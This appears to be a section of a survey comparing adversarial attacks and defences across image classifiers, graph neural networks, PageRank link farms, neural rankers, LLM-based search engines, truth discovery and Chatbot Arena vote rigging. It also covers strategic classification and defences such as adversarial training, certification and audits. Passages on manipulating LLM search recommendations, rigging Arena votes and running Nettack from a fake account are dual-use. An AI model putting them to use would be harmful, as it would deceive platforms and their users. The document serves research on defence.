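A network of a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, too many for an attack that computes a gradient for every pair. PR-BCD avoids this by working on a random block of pairs at a time. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on a citation network with 170,000 nodes. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues found that many attacks and defences still did not scale well to large graphs.

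Fake-account detection is a natural use for GNNs, and Zügner and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change how a system classifies another account. Their experiments, like the others in this section, used research datasets and did not attack a working detector.

Someone who runs a fake account controls the target, so he could attempt the stronger, direct attack. But he can't add links on his own, because other people have to accept his requests. With three contacts, he would need five more to use Nettack's full budget. If 55% of strangers accept, as in the estimate for Facebook, that takes about nine requests. The platform can see the four that fail and when he sent each request. Nettack's limit on the distribution of links doesn't hide either.

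## What the cases share with image attacks, and where they differ

The table compares the attack on an image classifier with the eight other cases. It describes the main studies of each, so individual attacks may differ.

| Target | What the attacker changes | Goal | Budget | Knowledge | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Pixels | A wrong label | Size of the change | The whole model, or only its outputs | Gradient steps, sometimes on a surrogate | Experiments on test images |
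| PageRank | Pages and links | A higher score for one page | Money for pages and domains | The published formula | Algebra, which gives the best farm exactly | Real link farms |
| Neural ranker | Words or sentences in a document | A higher rank | Number of words, similarity of meaning | The order of results, or the whole model | Gradients, greedy tests of real words, language models | Experiments on search benchmarks |
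| Search engine built on a language model | Product descriptions and web pages | A recommendation or citation | Often only length or wording | The model's answers, sometimes its weights | A language model proposes texts and the attacker keeps the best | Mostly simulations, some tests on commercial products |
| Shredder Challenge board | Positions of puzzle pieces | Ruined progress | Time and accounts | The visible board | Trial and error | A real attack |
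| Truth discovery | Fake workers' answers | Wrong estimates for chosen items | Number of fake workers, range of honest answers | The method and some or all honest answers | Gradient steps on a bilevel problem | Simulations, partly with real answers |
| Chatbot Arena | Votes | A higher rank for one model | Number of battles and accounts | Public ratings or past votes | Greedy choice of each vote | Simulations with real past votes |
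| Link prediction | Visible links | A low score or rank for a hidden pair | Number of links | The network around the pair | Greedy algorithms and simple rules | Simulations on real networks |
| Graph neural network | Links and node features | Wrong labels | Number of changes | The graph, sometimes the model | Greedy choice, or gradients through training | Experiments on research datasets |

Only link farms and the shredder puzzle provide detailed evidence of attacks outside experiments. Neither the spammers nor the saboteur needed any mathematics. The gradients and surrogates in the other rows come from researchers, who often took them from the image literature. Some of the resemblance between the cases therefore comes from borrowed methods, and real attackers might behave differently.

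### What the cases have in common

The general formula from the first section covers every row, whether the perturbation is a list of brightness changes or a batch of votes.

The attackers also face similar obstacles and get around them in similar ways. PRADA's attacker can't see inside the ranker, so he trains a BERT model on its results to imitate it. Nettack works out its changes on a simplified network and transfers them to the real one. When the best perturbation is too hard to compute, researchers use gradient steps or a greedy algorithm instead. The greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result, both in collecting links for a web page and in cutting links to hide a friendship.

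Defences have failed in similar ways too. Mujkanovic and colleagues compare the graph defences they broke with ten methods for detecting altered images that Carlini and Wagner had earlier got past. They also borrowed the loss from one of Carlini and Wagner's image attacks. This loss measures the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its highest score for a wrong one.

This loss works well against a single node but wastes budget in an attack on a whole graph. Pushing a node's gap from +1 to −1 creates an error, while pushing another's from −1 to −3 changes the average gap just as much but creates no new error, because the model had already misclassified that node. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used a version that levels off once a node is clearly misclassified.

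According to *GPromptShield* (2026), most graph defences fail against adaptive attacks because they rely on one property to separate false links from real ones. The attacker then uses only false links that look real by that measure. Similarly, spammers made their link farms irregular, and the simulated vote riggers on Chatbot Arena voted normally in a fifth of their battles. Some graph researchers now test their defences against adaptive attacks, as in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026).

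### Vorobeychik's comparison and strategic classification

Vorobeychik argues that adversarial problems in different fields differ mainly in the cost function. For networks, researchers usually define it as the number of changed links. For text, the number of changed words is a poor measure of whether the meaning is preserved, so researchers have turned to distances between embeddings, which still don't capture the meaning of whole sentences.

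He thinks some of these differences are accidental. Early security research used the sum of absolute changes or the Euclidean norm, while image research prefers the Euclidean or maximum norm. He attributes this more to each field's habits than to any analysis of what attackers can do.

Vorobeychik extends the comparison to strategic classification, which studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision but are not attackers in the usual sense. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which designs a classifier, and a Contestant, who can change his features at a cost. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly by his original features, and knows that he will make whatever change serves him best.

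Suppose a college wants applicants whose unaided test score is at least 70. Coaching costs $100 a point, and a place is worth $1,000 to each applicant. If the college sets the bar at 70, everyone who starts between 60 and 70 will pay for enough coaching to reach it. If the college raises the bar to 80, only applicants who start above 70 can reach it for less than $1,000, so the college admits the people it wanted. But an applicant who starts at 72 has to spend $800 on coaching. If he doesn't know about the coaching, the college wrongly rejects him, much as adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

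In the general formula, the change in the applicant's score is the perturbation and admission is the target output. Research on strategic classification usually assumes simpler cost functions, such as a fixed amount per point, because they make the best classifier easier to calculate. Vorobeychik was surprised by how little the two fields had learned from each other. He cites a 2021 paper on making strategic classification practical, which never mentions adversarial training.

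He finds that algorithmic recourse uses the same calculation as an attack, but to help rejected applicants. It tells them the smallest change that would get them accepted.

One objection is that an applicant wants to win a place, whereas an adversary in the image literature gains from every error, so his aim is the exact opposite of accurate classification. Vorobeychik replies that maximising error was always just a stand-in for what real attackers want, and that adversarial training works with perturbations from any source, including a model of how people behave.

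In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) measured how much a classifier's performance suffers when its designers assume purely malicious opponents. They trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier adversarially and tested it against opponents with different aims.

| What the opponent wants | Accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 45.5% |
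| One of three particular wrong labels | 58.5% |
| One particular wrong label | 69.9% |
| Nothing (no attack) | 79.8% |

An ordinary classifier scored 93.1% when nobody attacked, so preparing for the worst opponent cost 13.3 points when there was none.

Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training a classifier only against a chosen set of possible attacker aims. An online seller, for example, will try to make a product look better, so the classifier doesn't have to resist changes that make the product look worse. If the set includes every possible aim, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training. This supports Vorobeychik's claim about the mathematics, but it shows that the attacker's goal matters as well as his costs. Narrowing the set usually preserved more accuracy on unaltered images, but it risks leaving out the attacker's actual aim.

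Other researchers are more cautious about the connection. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) compares strategic classification with malicious noise, where an adversary corrupts some training examples. The two distort the data so differently that it is unclear whether results for one should hold for the other.

People can also change their features by genuinely improving. Coaching might teach the applicant only tricks for the test, or it might make him a better student, in which case the college should want to admit him. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) acknowledges that strategic and adversarial learning are connected but describes it as an open question whether similar connections hold when people improve.

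### Where the comparison breaks down

Two attackers can alter two photographs without affecting each other. Two sellers who want the top place in a ranking cannot both have it. Vorobeychik acknowledges that the general formula is a poor model of such contests and suggests another. If there are *k* places, person *i*'s payoff is

$$u_i = \mathbf{1}\big[R_i \le k\big] - c(\delta_i)$$

*R_i* is the person's rank after everyone has made their changes. The first term is 1 if that rank earns a place and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is again the cost of the change.

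Suppose ten sellers compete for three recommendations worth $100 each. If the seller ranked fourth spends $20 on a better description and moves up to third, that seller gains $80 after the expense, and the displaced seller loses $100. If all ten spend $20 on equally effective rewriting, the order stays the same and they have spent $200 for nothing. Vorobeychik wrote in 2023 that there was remarkably little work on strategic classification with a limited number of places. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites several studies published since 2025 on how strategic people affect one another.

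Image attacks also assume a correct label that the attack leaves unchanged. Truth discovery and link prediction have something similar, though the system can't observe it directly. An attack doesn't change what the temperature will be or whether two people know each other. On Chatbot Arena, however, only the votes determine which model people prefer, and a false vote can differ from an honest one only in the voter's motive.

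Graph neural networks fall in between, because false links can change a node's most likely class. A model that keeps its old answer after such a change is over-robust. Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness by spreading the known labels along the links and combining them with the network's predictions. In one setting, it fell from 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's measured robustness to 20.9%, without loss of accuracy.

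Outside image research, the attack budget often has little to do with what a person would notice. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that earlier attacks on whole graphs often allowed more than 100 times as many changes as the average node has links. With that budget, an attacker could replace the entire neighbourhoods of many nodes. They designed an attack that limits the changes to each node as well as the total.

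An attack that needs only a few changes may still be unrealistic if the attacker can't make them. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that real adversaries may not be able to rewrite any link they like, so robustness matters much more in some applications than in others. For crowds and link farms, the practical limit is usually the price of accounts or domains, which the operator can often influence. A voting site can make accounts more expensive, but the maker of an image classifier can't charge people for changing pixels in their own photographs.

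PageRank, truth discovery, Chatbot Arena and link prediction compute their results directly from the data under attack, and a graph neural network often trains on it. Adversarial training starts from correctly labeled examples, but a voting site has no set of votes that it knows to be honest. Vorobeychik notes that poisoning is often easier to defend against than to plan, because the operator can remove suspicious records before or during training.

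Repeated use of a system complicates this further. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes research on performative prediction, in which people respond to a classifier repeatedly and the data change over time. The same happens with a search engine when site owners rewrite their pages to suit its latest ranking method.

The formula is least useful for the shredder saboteur, who attacked for fun and didn't try to find the most destructive moves.

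### Does such a general pattern predict anything?

The formula is so general that it also describes a burglar, who chooses the action that gets him what he wants within limits of time and risk. It is therefore unsurprising that it covers link farms and false votes. Broad classification schemes, such as the unified threat model that Papernot and colleagues built around the attacker's goals and capabilities, help to organise the field but have the same problem, because almost any attack fits into them somewhere.

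A better test is whether a result from one setting holds in another where it could have failed. Based on image research, graph defences were likely to look much weaker under adaptive attacks, and all seven that Mujkanovic and colleagues tested lost a large part of their reported advantage. Bojchevski and Günnemann's robustness certificate is a clearer example, because it reuses a method for raising a page's PageRank.

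These successes come from specific similarities. The graph defences resembled the image defences in that both had passed tests against attackers who didn't know about them. The certificate works because PageRank appears in both problems. The general formula would have been the same without either similarity, so no one could have predicted these results from the formula alone.

### Defences that have carried over

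Adversarial training works on rankers after some changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, minimise

$$\lambda L_{\text{nat}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the ordinary ranking loss on documents with known relevance. The second term compares the ranking before and after PRADA-style attacks on some of the documents, and grows when the order changes. It needs no relevance labels, so the method can also learn from unlabelled documents. The weight λ balances the two terms and was 0.5 in the main tests.

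Measuring how much an attack changed a ranking is harder than checking whether it changed an image's label. If an attack moves one document from 100th place to first, the 99 documents above it each drop only one place. A measure of change across the whole list may therefore be small, although the user now sees the wrong result at the top. For this reason, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of comparing the lists, and the two based on order worked better than the one based on the distribution of scores.

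The next table shows their results for a BERT ranker. The mean reciprocal rank gives a query 1 point if the relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with no points below tenth place.

| Training | Mean reciprocal rank, no attack | Under attack | Attacked passages that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
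| New method, best version under attack | 0.389 | 0.373 | 36.1% |

Standard adversarial training made the ranker slightly worse on unaltered passages, as it does with images. The new method avoided this loss, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the unlabelled documents. But they tested it only against the kind of attack used in training, which replaces words with synonyms, and left other attacks to future work, so the results don't show that it would withstand a whole added sentence like CRAFT's.

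Some of the early success of adversarial training on graphs came from flawed tests, in which the models had already seen the test nodes and the original graph during training. A defence could therefore store the original graph and keep giving the same answers after the graph was altered. It would be perfectly robust to attacks, but it would also ignore every genuine change to the network.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues found that models were doing something similar. In earlier work, an ordinary model first guessed the labels of the test nodes from the original graph, and the final model then trained on those guesses. This step accounted for most of the reported gain, and adversarial training without it sometimes made the model less robust.

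The researchers then kept the test nodes out of training and used a more flexible network, which learns how much weight to give to a node's immediate neighbours and to nodes further away. In one test on Cora-ML, an attack lowered accuracy about a quarter as much with adversarial training as with standard training. The researchers rank adversarial training among the best defences against false links. However, the attacks came after training, so the result doesn't extend to poisoning.

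Certificates also needed a new definition for rankers. An image certificate guarantees that one label will stay the same, but a small change in the order of a long list rarely matters. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, instead guarantee that no document ranked below the top *K* can enter it. They cite figures showing that the first search result gets 36.4% of clicks and the tenth only 2.2%.

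CertDR adapts randomised smoothing, a technique from image and text classification. It scores many versions of a document, each with words replaced at random from lists of synonyms, and averages the scores. Swapping in a synonym can change the average only to the extent that the new word's list differs from the old word's. Suppose the two lists have nine of their ten words in common. One swap can then affect at most a tenth of the versions, and because every score lies between 0 and 1, the average moves by at most 0.1. With 20 such swaps, the limit rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so the guarantee is very weak.

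Wu and colleagues reported that CertDR defended rankers better than the methods they compared it with. Liu and colleagues later found that it did worse than standard adversarial training and lowered the BERT ranker's score on unaltered passages from 0.383 to 0.320. They also measured successful attacks on CertDR differently, so the attack success rates are hard to compare. CertDR's guarantee covers only words from the synonym lists, not new sentences.

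*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) notes that most graph defences are rules of thumb without a certificate or any other guarantee, and that researchers have explored defences less for graphs than for images.

Robust averages also help in more than one setting. Fang and colleagues protect truth discovery by taking the median of several group averages, and one of the graph defences uses a kind of median over neighbours. Vorobeychik describes a related result in economics, where people report the numbers used to fit a model. Each person wants the model to be accurate for themselves, but if it is fitted by minimising the sum of absolute errors, no group can gain by lying together.

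A robust average, of which the median is the simplest case, limits the effect of an extreme answer but not of a large number of false identities. Suppose five people want a room at 18, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. The average is 20.8, and the last person can raise it to 23.8 by claiming to want 40. The median stays at 20 whether he says 25 or 40. But if he says 40 and adds three fake people who also ask for 40, the median rises to 31.

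### Defences that belong to one setting

Adversarial training and smoothing change how a model responds to its input, so researchers can apply them to another trained model once they have redefined the loss or the guarantee. Other defences control who may contribute or what happens after a contribution, and depend on how the particular system works. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that changes to the wider system and its procedures can be an effective defence, and that earlier research focused too much on the model.

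Identity checks make it harder to rig Chatbot Arena or flood a survey, because those attacks need many accounts, but one person with one account can still upload an altered photograph. Rollback requires a record of earlier states and a way to tell when the damage began. The Shredder Challenge team had both and could restore its puzzle. An image classifier has no shared board to restore, and correcting a ranking afterwards helps little if bets on it have already paid out.

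Incentives work only on people who have something to lose. Vorobeychik and two colleagues studied audits, in which an organisation checks some of the information people report about themselves and penalises those who lied. Suppose a false claim brings a benefit of $1,000, and anyone caught loses the benefit and pays a $4,000 fine. Lying stops being worthwhile once the organisation checks more than a fifth of the claims. An applicant for a social service may have to pay such a fine, but someone with a fake account can avoid it by abandoning the account.

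Ideally, an organisation would find a rule under which nobody gains by lying. Under the revelation principle, a theorem in economics, any result an organisation can achieve when people lie strategically can also be achieved with a rule that makes honesty their best choice. But the theorem assumes that people can claim to be anything. Vorobeychik cites a proof by Zhang and Conitzer that the principle can fail when people can misreport only up to a limit, such as the usual limits on how much an attacker can change an image.

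If applicants can inflate their scores by at most 5 points, a college that sets the bar at 70 will admit everyone with a true score of at least 65. If it lowered the bar to 65 so that these applicants didn't need to exaggerate, those with a true score of 60 would inflate theirs to 65 and get in too. To admit only applicants with a true score of at least 65, the college has to keep the bar at 70 and accept that some of them exaggerated.
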